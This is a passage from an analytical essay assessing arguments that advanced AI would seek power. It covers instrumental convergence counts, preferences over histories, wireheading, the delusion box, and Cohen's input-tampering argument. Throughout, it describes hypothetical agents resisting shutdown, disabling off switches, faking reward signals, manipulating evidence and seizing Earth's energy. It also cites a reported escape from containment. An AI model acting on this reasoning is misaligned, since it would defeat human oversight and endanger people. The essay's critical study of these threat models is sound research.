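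Given any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because there can still be strong tendencies among three or more options. Any two plans may be equally likely to beat each other even though nearly all the plans that could come out best begin with the same step.

Gallow finds such a tendency in a game he calls "Take or Wait?". Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are four prizes and she must take the last one if she reaches it, the game has the same structure as the four-state tree. The first prize has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so the probability that she waits on the first day is three quarters. With 100 prizes, it is 99 per cent. The bias towards having more choices later is therefore not always small, even on Gallow's own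 assumptions.

He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If the scores of the worlds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action varies with a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(w)²), summed over all worlds w,

where P(w) is the probability that the action leads to w. For an action with one certain result this is σ. For an action that might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability it is σ/2. The uncertain action averages over good and bad worlds, so it is seldom the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions that differ in this way have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen.

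The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits her to the first prize. She compares the better of two worlds with a single world, so under Gallow's assumptions she keeps her desires with probability two thirds.

Gallow thinks these biases give weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. More choices need not mean a longer life. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Far more plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with randomly chosen desires who commits to a plan at the outset will probably pull the trigger. He also does not think it obvious that a world without people would offer her more choices, since agents constantly force decisions on one another. The result of an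 attempt to eliminate people would also depend on how they responded, which leaves a good deal to chance.

The roulette case shows that keeping options open and staying alive are different things. It has less force against the prediction that machines will resist shutdown, because the safe option in the game keeps Sia alive but gives her nothing further to choose, whereas for most machines survival preserves later choices and shutdown removes them. Gallow allows that keeping options open and staying alive can coincide in particular decisions. In an online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, he answered a reader who had asked about actions that open up more choices but have less predictable results. He said that the bias towards more choices and the bias towards predictable results conflict in such cases, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

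Later writers have used his results both to support and to criticise the thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about what an AI agent loses when humans override it, treats them as partial support for instrumental convergence but accepts that the size of the effect is an open question.

Gallow says critics should direct their objections at his way of spreading probability over desires, and ask which distribution would be better. The independence assumption looks like the weakest part of his approach, because most imaginable objectives assign similar values to similar worlds. If A, B and C in the four-state tree differ only in the colour of a lamp that the machine does not care about, they count as one outcome, "on", and the share falls back to one half. This problem affects Turner's count as much as Gallow's.

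### Counting sheep, and counting crimes

Thorstad exploits this weakness in his Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-state tree, replacing "off" with nine dream states would leave three of the twelve final states on the "on" side, so the share of reward functions that favours staying on would fall from three quarters to one quarter.

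Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make machines safe. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them similarly, but then we could no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

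Most proponents would presumably give the second answer, and it is the better one. An agent that wants paperclips finds none in any of the nine dream states, and adding more dream states would not change that. The world outside differs from Dreamland in matter, energy and much else that an objective might reward. But this defence relies on a claim about which features objectives reward, and the theorems do not supply that claim. Dreamland therefore shows that the number of states is relevant only if the states differ in ways the agent cares about, but it does not show that machines would accept shutdown.

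Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without trying to disempower anyone. "Power" in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues largely concede this, writing that they do not yet understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

Thorstad's remaining criticism is that an orbit tells us little about any actual agent. An agent maximises the utility function it has, and the relabelled versions play no part in its decisions. The most natural argument for their relevance is that the agent could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady in the street whom he can help, rob, blackmail or murder. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The case has the same structure as the four-state tree, and 18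 of the 24 relabellings favour a crime. It does not follow that he was lucky to become someone who helps. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more likely to commit one.

This is a strong objection to reading the three quarters as a probability, and Turner and colleagues anticipated part of it. They say that without prior information one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power, but that people do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The example of the old lady does not settle that question. Thorstad is reliable because of his upbringing and moral understanding, and the dispute is over whether training makes machines equally reliable. He expects a superintelligent system with imperfect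 but substantial moral learning to reach that level of reliability. The theorems give no reason to think otherwise, because they do not model learning.

Turner has expressed a related doubt about his own framework. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say that they speak of reward functions "somewhat loosely" when describing a trained agent's goals. Turner had argued elsewhere that year that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If so, a proof about the optimal policies for a reward function does not directly describe a system trained on it.

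Retargetability can avoid this problem because it can apply to the whole training process. The setting is then the reward function, and the result is the trained system's behaviour, whether or not the system cares about reward. The counting argument holds if, for each reward function that produces a system willing to be switched off, several rearranged versions produce a system that resists. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they label this speculation. They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern, including systems aligned with human interests and systems that nobody can retarget.

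## What changes when preferences are about whole histories

The counts in the previous section gave one utility to each final state of the world, but the four axioms apply to any set of outcomes. The modeller can define an outcome as a final state, a year of successive states, or a complete record of what the agent did and perceived. Step 2 is the claim that a capable agent's utility function is about outcomes in a fairly ordinary sense, such as how many parcels arrive. Without that claim, an expected-utility maximiser could behave in any way.

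### Shah's construction

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any agent's behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. If the function assigns 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other history, the agent has achieved the highest utility available. Grace, who notes that others had seen this before Shah, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. Its behaviour is optimal under a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

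Shah's example is a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator. This robot does not protect anything. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the history with a utility of 1 includes that breakdown. A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, by contrast, would have reason to protect its power supply and stock up on spare parts, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent version of it would be a threat.

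The construction needs an adjustment when an agent can shut itself down. Shah originally gave the agent one point for every step at which it does what its policy prescribes. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at step one, press its own off switch at step two, and twitch in any other situation. Following the policy earns 2 points. If the robot refuses to press the switch, it loses the point for step two but can earn 8 more by twitching from step three through step ten, for a total of 9. An agent that maximised this sum would resist shutdown. A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that giving no further points after the first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah accepted the correction and said he had been assuming that the agent never stops.

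The fruit trader's circular swaps can be excused in the same way, because an apple at noon and an apple at one o'clock belong to different histories. Philosophers call this way of describing options fine individuation, and some worry that it makes the axioms trivial.

Shah later gave a simpler reason to doubt that the theorem could show that advanced AI is dangerous. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict exactly what each action will do. Three of the four axioms barely apply there, since they concern gambles or options that the AI cannot compare. That leaves transitivity, and it would be very surprising if transitivity alone implied that the AI would take over the world.

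He did not conclude that AI is safe. He agreed that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitches, but said this is a fact about what people want from machines. He also expected a system with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function someone can write down must be fairly simple. About a year later he said he had become more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, because deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by rewarding what it does) now seemed to him a more plausible route to advanced AI.

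### Final states, state histories and records of action

Suppose the delivery robot can either wait at a red light or drive through it and then wait outside the depot. The parcels arrive at the same minute either way, and nobody is hurt. A utility function over final states must give both journeys the same score if they leave the world in the same state. It cannot score keeping a promise or obeying a traffic law higher than breaking it unless the breach changes the final state.

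A utility function over state histories can assign the journeys different values, because in one of them the van was in the junction while the light was red. It can reward a process as well as a result. It still cannot distinguish between commands that have the same effect, such as braking and doing nothing when the van is already at a standstill.

An action-observation history includes the agent's commands as well as its observations. A utility function over these histories can therefore penalise a robot for trying to disable its off switch, even if the attempt fails and changes nothing else. Every policy also maximises some utility function of this kind, and Shah's construction relies on this.

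In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this distinction to explain why Yudkowsky and Shah seem to disagree. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents with preferences over future states of the world, for which circular trades are clearly wasteful. Shah considers agents with preferences over universe-histories, which may want exactly that sequence of trades.

The boundary between states and histories depends on how much detail a state includes. If the van keeps a log of every command, a full description of the final state contains the log, so two journeys that differ only in a useless command end in different states. Shah therefore doubted that switching from histories to world states would be enough to make the argument work. He thought the states would have to be very coarse, covering only the features that people care about.

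### Counting the tree again

In the four-state tree, staying on was best in three quarters of the assignments when each final state had its own utility. The count changes if outcomes are action-observation histories instead of final states.

Suppose that "off" disconnects the motors while the program keeps running and, at the next step, issues one of three commands, a, b or c. If the machine is on, the command brings about A, B or C. If the motors are disconnected, the commands have no effect, but they still make three different histories. The six histories, three on each branch, can be ranked in 720 ways. A history that begins with "on" comes first in 360 of them, so the share of rankings that favour staying on has fallen from three quarters to one half.

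The swapping argument leads to the same answer. Swapping the utilities of "off, then a" and "on, then a", and likewise for b and c, turns every assignment that favours staying on into one that favours switching off, and vice versa, so neither side can have a majority.

The difference grows with time. The table counts the outcomes when the machine issues ten commands after its first choice, with three commands available at each step. While the machine is on, each command moves the world into A, B or C.

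| What counts as one outcome | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Share of rankings that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| State history | 1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| Action-observation history | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

The case for staying on is much stronger when preferences are over state histories, because a machine that is on can take the world through many sequences of states, and only one is possible if it is off. Staying on has no such advantage when preferences are over action-observation histories. A count that treats preferences over "whole histories" as a single category would miss this difference.

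Turner reached the general conclusion that most utility functions over action-observation histories do not favour survival, resources or open options, so learning that an agent obeys the axioms over such histories provides no information about what it will do. If each history gets a random utility between 0 and 1, the optimal policy will usually look like random twitching. For final states, however, he found that obeying the axioms is some evidence that an agent will try to stay switched on.

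The equal split depends on two features of the example. First, the program keeps issuing commands after "off". If shutdown also stopped the program, the "off" branch would have a single history, and the share that favours staying on would return to three quarters. Second, every command has only one possible result. If each command on the "on" branch could instead lead to either of two observations with equal probability, and utilities followed a normal distribution, the averaging effect that Gallow described would make the machine switch off about 60 per cent of the time. Neither change restores a general tendency to seek power, but the figure of one half would not hold for every machine.

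A LessWrong commenter illustrated the contrast with chess. A program that looks only one move ahead and scores each move at random will play random moves, because nothing connects the score of this move to the position twenty moves later. A program that searches deeply and scores only the final result will try to build a dominant position first. The commenter added that the same is true of a variant in which each player tries to be checkmated. A player needs control of the board to force either result, so the first half of the game looks much like ordinary chess.

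Another formal model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, contains the same assumption in a different place. They divide a simple universe into regions, one of which holds resources that the agent could use elsewhere. If the agent doesn't care what happens in that region and would get strictly higher utility by using the resources, every optimal strategy uses them. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that already have some use for resources, which excludes the twitching robot, because no amount of extra matter or energy can raise its utility.

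### The exchange of 2026

The argument under Shah's post resumed in 2026, when a critic wrote that Shah had misunderstood how the coherence argument works. According to the critic, almost any training that grades later results will penalise strategies that run in circles, just as natural selection penalises animals that do so. Training would therefore remove a preference such as placing infinite value on histories full of circular trades, even though someone can always describe an agent that has it. As evidence, the critic cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI systems hacked their way out of the environment meant to contain them. The critic thought agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

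A defender of Shah answered that the argument needs two premises. The first, which needs its own justification, is that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will pursue dangerous instrumental goals. Competence alone does not establish the first premise, because an agent whose only desire is to reject planning and act at random could satisfy that desire with perfect competence and never seek power.

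The defender thought that the critic had supplied a good candidate for the first part. Developers train systems to bring about outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the system got the right result. Developers might also do this because of competition, or because they carelessly fail to look for an alternative. The defender expected future powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But there is no proof that they must, and the defender considered this important for anyone trying to build a safe system.

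Part of the dispute was over the term "coherence arguments", which another participant wanted to cover the prediction about training as well as the theorems. The defender replied that a forecast of what AI developers will do is a different kind of claim from a result about utility functions. The defender is right however the term is used, because the forecast needs different evidence and a proof about utility functions doesn't support it.

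The defender also imagined a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils want the ticker to show their favourite funny numbers and do not care about finishing with lots of fake money. They therefore leave large and obvious profits untaken. A commenter answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that people with coherent strategies would then dominate the trading. That seems correct, but it is an argument about selection by wealth. A pupil who saw their favourite number before going broke may have got everything they wanted. The reply works for AI only if training or competition selects for outcomes as a market selects for money, which returns to the first part of the argument.

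Training of this kind could also remove some preferences over histories and leave others. Suppose one system cares only about passing a test, while another also cares about never lying. If lying doesn't help on any of the training tasks, both systems get the same grades, so training doesn't favour either. Trading in circles, however, lowers the agent's grade whenever the grader counts money, so training will tend to eliminate it. The critic's argument is therefore convincing against arbitrary preferences over histories, but weaker against a system that wants results and has a few settled preferences about how it gets them. Which of these training tends to produce is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

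One commenter suggested that if any part of a system has goals, that part will tend to remove the rest of the system's behaviour, leaving a full maximiser. Shah thought this might be right, but said that a proof would have to assume something about the rest of the system. An agent that wants results and also wants to keep its word has no obvious reason to get rid of its own honesty.

Grace notes that the worrying conclusion can be reached without the coherence theorems. If a system pursues goals very competently, it will probably be better than people at getting what it wants, so any mismatch between its goals and ours is a serious risk. This version makes the assumption about goals explicit, which is roughly what Shah asked for.

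### Does simplicity bring outcomes back?

Most utility functions over long histories are too complicated to exist in any machine. With three commands at each step, there are more possible histories after about 170 steps than atoms in the observable universe, so a function that gives each history an unrelated utility would need an impossibly large table. Any real machine must follow a shorter rule, and critics of Shah have argued that shorter rules are more likely to be about the state of the world.

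Ronny Fernandez developed this idea by asking when it is worth describing a system as an expected-utility maximiser. A short program that prints "twitch" again and again would predict the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one with the highest utility would also predict it, but would be much longer and predict nothing extra. By contrast, most people will predict a chess engine's next move better by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez counts a system as goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it, and he expects most such systems to value survival and computing power.

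Shah replied that this measures the observer's ignorance as much as the system. Many people without technical training find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez's account can partly avoid this by using the length of the shortest accurate program, which does not depend on what a particular observer knows. Another commenter objected that, to find out whether the maximiser model fits a proposed system best, one has to work out how the system would behave and compare this with what various maximisers would do. By then one could probably tell directly whether the system would deceive people.

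Favouring simple utility functions also does not exclude the harmless cases. "Issue command a at every step" is about as short as a rule can be, and so is "drive the motor with a random number generator". Short rules include both rules about conduct and rules about results, in proportions we cannot infer from their shortness. Weighting utility functions by simplicity removes the basis for Turner's equal split, but it does not by itself restore the three-quarters figure.

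A different suggestion, which Turner endorsed, starts from the structure of the world. In a strategy game with many units and buildings, almost nothing a player does nearby has a lasting effect on distant parts of the map. Only a few quantities, such as gold or timber, carry over. Players who want to control anything far away or much later will therefore compete for those quantities, whatever their goals. This would explain why preferences about distant outcomes lead to competition for resources while preferences about one's own next command do not. The idea is still a sketch, and Turner said he would like to see how it works out in more structured models.

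### What a developer could use

The researcher Abram Demski thought Turner's result might help with a stalled, informal debate over whether the difference between AI with goals and AI without them is crucial. Turner had identified one large class of coherent preferences that lead to the behaviour one expects of agents with goals, and another that leads to essentially random behaviour. Demski called this a plausible formal stand-in for the distinction, though he was not sure how it should move the debate forward. He also said he had once argued that AI would be safe if people built it as a tool, but had changed his mind because even a tool must optimise strongly to be very capable.

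The reassuring half of Turner's result is that most objectives over action-observation histories do not favour power. Demski's doubt about tools points to the problem with this, which is that for the same reason most of these objectives do not favour anything else a customer would pay for. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel only by issuing one particular sequence of ten commands, with three options each time. If its utility function over these histories is drawn at random, the chance that its best history delivers the parcel is 1 in 59,049. Making the robot more competent does not help, because it was already pursuing its objective perfectly.

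A developer who wants parcels delivered despite roadworks and flat tyres has to give similar scores to the many histories in which the parcels arrive and lower scores to the rest, so the objective is largely about an outcome. In the six-history tree, if the developer wants B, the only history that contains it begins with "on". Requiring a useful result therefore gives the agent back the reason to keep running that the recount removed.

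A system can be useful without acting on preferences about the world. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds routes for people and does not try to gain resources. A critic replied that Google Maps searches within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own, and any good model of the world would include the fact that resources are useful. Such a system would therefore know how to seek power, but it would not necessarily do so, because a system can represent a plan without having any preference for carrying it out.

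A developer can also combine preferences about results with preferences about conduct. The chess robot expected to win 70 games if it left its off switch alone and 95 if it disabled the switch. If its objective also subtracts 30 for issuing the disabling command, disabling the switch is worth only 65, so the robot leaves it alone. The robot is still an expected-utility maximiser and good at chess. But if a stronger robot could win 200 games by disabling the switch, a penalty of 30 would not stop it. More generally, a commenter on Byrnes's work wrote that arguments from coherence begin to fail only when an agent's preferences about its immediate actions are stronger than its preferences about what those actions lead to.

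## Objectives defined on observations and reward signals

Many designs score only a small part of an agent's action-observation history, a number called the reward that the agent receives at each step. An objective about this signal can lead to very different behaviour from an objective about the world.

Suppose the delivery robot has a counter that goes up whenever a sensor on a doorstep detects a parcel. One utility function could score the number of parcels delivered, and another the number on the counter. Both produce the same behaviour while the counter is accurate and the robot can't touch it, but not once the robot learns how to edit it. Editing the counter achieves nothing under the first function and leaves the robot worse informed, whereas under the second, typing in 100 is as good as delivering 100 parcels, and much quicker. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading,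 a word that recalls 1950s experiments in which psychologists stimulated rats' brains through electrodes.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied the problem with an imaginary device, called a delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent perceives only the result. Ring and Orseau gave the box to four idealised agents with different objectives.

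The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 every time. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it would get by leaving the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

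p > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.6, this happens when p reaches about 0.71.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. Suppose that actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, but three fake observations from the box would also show the goal as reached. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, its expected score is p/8 from using the box and 1/1,024 from actually reaching the goal, so it will use the box if p is greater than 1/128.

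The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box show something monotonous. This agent and the goal-seeking agent both replace their observations and can no longer see the world, while the reward-seeking agent alters only its reward and still can. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It learns nothing about the world from output it wrote, so it does not keep using the box.

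Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to overwrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that repeats one action and makes the box show 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent now gets 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise. An agent that aims only to preserve its code would have the same utility function, so the two behave identically. The goal-seeking agent might look for safety before using the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to get it. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for danger means making prediction errors.

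They present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and show that the reward-seeking and survival agents are identical only in the special case. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, because it does what its designers intended. But an agent that does not deceive itself may still be dangerous to others, because one that tries to learn as much as possible could benefit from more instruments, energy and freedom to experiment, including on people.

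### Why a sum of rewards is unlike an arbitrary objective

In the previous section, a random objective over action-observation histories was as likely to favour switching off as staying on. A reward-seeking agent's objective is also defined on those histories, but it leads the agent to protect its own survival.

Suppose a machine chooses "on" or "off", and then at each of ten steps issues a command to set its reward reading to 0 or 1. After "off", the reading stays at 0 whatever the command. If utility is the sum of the readings, staying on can yield 10 and switching off always yields 0. If instead every full record of commands and readings has its own random utility, each choice allows 1,024 records, and the best record is equally likely to follow either choice.

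Now suppose the random utilities depend only on the readings. A machine that stays on can produce any of 1,024 sequences of readings, while one that switches off can produce only the sequence of ten zeros. Staying on is then better unless that sequence has the highest utility, in which case the two are equal. Control over the signal therefore becomes valuable once the objective no longer depends on the agent's own commands. Adding up rewards strengthens the effect, because the same reading is good at every step, so anything that secures the signal now also raises later rewards.

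Developers could hardly train a system on a fully arbitrary objective. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* questions whether general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. If every history had its own unrelated score, a system would learn nothing from one history about the scores of others.

### Dewey's alternative

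Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should apply a utility function to its estimate of what will happen, instead of maximising a reward it receives. A robot of this kind would use its current utility function to judge a plan to edit its counter. It would predict that the counter will read 100 but that no parcels will arrive, so it would give the plan a low score.

Developers may not be able to write that function down. According to the LessWrong summary *Value learning*, Dewey's agent therefore considers all possible utility functions, weighted by how probable each one is. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent updates these weights as it acts and observes. The value of an action a is

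V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)],

where the outer sum is over possible histories h and the inner sum is over utility functions U.

The same post uses the example of a drone that can take a sandwich to the customer's home or workplace. Suppose both places are equally likely to be right, a correct delivery is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0. Guessing then has an expected value of 5. If checking the customer's calendar lowers the value by 1, checking first has an expected value of 9, so the drone checks.

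But the drone can influence the evidence. Suppose checking the calendar carries no penalty and a correct delivery to the workplace is worth only 6, because the sandwich gets cold. Reading the calendar is now worth 8 on average. If the drone treats any entry that says "home" as proof, it can overwrite the calendar and expect 10. If it treats an entry it wrote itself as carrying no information, overwriting is worth only 5. Dewey's proposal is therefore safe from this kind of tampering only if the learning rule distinguishes evidence the agent finds from evidence the agent creates.

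In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard also favours a utility function that the agent applies to its model of the world. The model has to be accurate. A person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair, and Hibbard says that agents with poor models will fail in similar ways, which are much simpler than wireheading.

Some writers have thought that wireheading might limit how dangerous a reward-seeking agent could become. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. This limit would apply only to some designs, since Ring and Orseau's agents do model where their code is stored. An agent with Dewey's kind of utility function has no reason to fake its counter, but it still has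 the usual reasons to stay switched on and gather resources for deliveries.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumptions

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from reward would probably cause a catastrophe even if its developers chose the reward well. Cohen explained the argument on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

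Cohen assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to do this to find out what each game rewards. With the magic box, two hypotheses fit all the agent's experience. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model it equals the number the camera reads.

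He also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test a hypothesis when it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by testing. He doesn't think this is inevitable, and has designed an agent that behaves differently, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that plan this way.

The argument also assumes that the agent does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program. The distal model, "winning earns reward", is much simpler than a proximal model that involves a computer on Earth recording wins, so the program would never test the proximal model. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

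Developers might try to rule out the proximal model by sometimes holding a false number in front of the camera and pressing a button to mark that reward as wrong. Cohen replies that the proximal model still fits the new data if the exception "unless someone presses the button" is added to it. He allows that enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

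The next assumption is that the agent gives up little reward by testing. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, control of the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right, and a test takes ten steps that would otherwise have earned 7 points. An agent that gives the proximal model a 1 per cent chance of being right expects to gain 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 per remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if more than about 2,333 steps remain. An agent that cares only about the next five rewards would not run it, and Cohen agrees that the argument does not apply to sufficiently short-sighted agents.

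The test could be to place a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model and sets out to maximise the number the camera records.

The remaining assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions could gain the power to secure its signal, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would tamper openly, because people would object if it covered its camera with a 1 and would switch it off. He also doubts that other AI systems could guard against a very advanced agent if they too would seize their reward given the chance, because that agent could offer them permanent maximum reward for staying out of the way.

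### What the last fraction of certainty is worth

Controlling a camera takes very little energy, so the argument needs a further step to reach a catastrophe. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter add that more energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, such as asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The agent would then compete with us for every joule on Earth. When an interviewer suggested that the agent could alter its own memory so that it always records full reward, Cohen replied that someone could still shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would have to prevent that as well.

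Suppose the agent can earn 1 point per step for a million steps, and loses everything if the signal fails. The table uses invented figures for how much each level of protection would reduce that risk. The last column shows the highest chance of immediate total failure the agent should accept to get that row's protection instead of the protection in the row above.

| Protection | Chance of losing the signal | Expected reward | Gain over the row above | Greatest risk worth taking |
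|---|---|---|---|---|
| A locked room | 1 in 100 | 990,000 | – | – |
| A guarded site | 1 in 10,000 | 999,900 | 9,900 | about 1 in 100 |
| A country's energy | 1 in 1 million | 999,999 | 99 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All energy on Earth | 1 in 10 million | 999,999.9 | 0.9 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

If taking the energy does not count against the agent's own objective, a gain of 0.9 points is enough reason for the agent to take it. Cohen makes this point with the same step in certainty, from one in a million to one in ten million. People may feel that using up energy is bad in itself, but he says it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

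Seeking more energy may still reduce the agent's own expected reward. If fighting people for the last of the energy carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeat, the agent should settle for a country's energy. If seizing a country's energy is just as risky, it should stop at the guarded site. Cohen accepts similar reasoning elsewhere, saying that an agent almost certain of its reward would hesitate to take its own computer apart because something might go wrong. The improvement is also tiny if the agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. All future reward is then worth only 100 points, and the last row's improvement is worth 0.00009. Losing a thousandth of a point to a distraction would outweigh it.

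The conclusion that the agent would seek unlimited resources therefore depends on three conditions: the agent is patient, extra energy always adds some safety, and conflict carries almost no risk. The last condition is the hardest to meet for an agent only slightly stronger than its opponents. It is much easier to meet once the agent has won, and by then the agent may see the remaining people as another threat to the camera.

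### Do trained systems value reward?

All of this concerns agents that try to maximise reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not usually produce such agents. In his view, reward makes a network more likely to repeat what it was doing when the reward arrived. If a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish and throw it away. The robot may later understand that the button strengthens these tendencies, but nothing has yet trained it to want the button pressed.

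Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in view, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. He adds that a robot that already cares about rubbish has a reason not to press its own button, because doing so could make it stop caring about rubbish.

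Some learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximises reward under certain conditions, but Turner says those conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He agrees that AIXI, the idealised agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, would kill people and then wirehead forever, but he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI as it improves.

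Cohen thinks an agent is unlikely to collect far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to. An agent playing a series of new video games has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can tamper with that evidence. He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. To him, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is so strongly biased towards the distal model that it never considers the other model.

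We can't tell from an agent's success in training on the video games whether it has learned to "get a high score" or to "get a high score that nobody has faked", because both objectives earn the same reward in any training run without tampering. A person who wants to win fairly also watches the score, but stops trusting it if someone tapes a higher number over the screen. In a 2026 talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx described a related puzzle about people, which is that whatever plays the role of reward in us should be both simple enough to be an innate learning signal and something we try to achieve.

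Turner allows for more reward-seeking than the title of his essay suggests. He expects reward to become a secondary motive in generally intelligent agents, and says that training on very different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, may favour this motive because the tasks share reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without building an explicit model of the environment. A network trained this way may still learn to plan. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which developers have since used to train many of the leading systems.

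Current systems exploit flawed tests, but a system that copies the expected answers into its code may be repeating a trick that worked in training, without caring about reward. A more direct test, suggested by Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, is whether the system reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can have only one.

An agent that fails this test could still try to take control of its reward. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A robot that cares only about rubbish would have this motive, but it would have no use for a camera that shows a 1 for a million years. How many resources it then sought would depend on how much rubbish it wanted to clear.

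## When seeking power would harm people, and when it would not pay

According to step 4, in our world an agent gains control at people's expense. But an agent that wants only a little more power, or wants things that people don't use, might harm nobody. An agent that expects to lose a fight also has a reason not to start it.

### How much power an agent would have to want

Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the last: power is useful to agents (Goal Realization), agents will pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). His bank-robbery example concerned the step from the first claim to the second, because predicting what an agent will pursue requires knowing what else it values.

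Whether Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true also depends on how much power agents would seek and how much harm they would do to get it. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild form of seeking power. Far fewer people seek power when doing so would seriously harm others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

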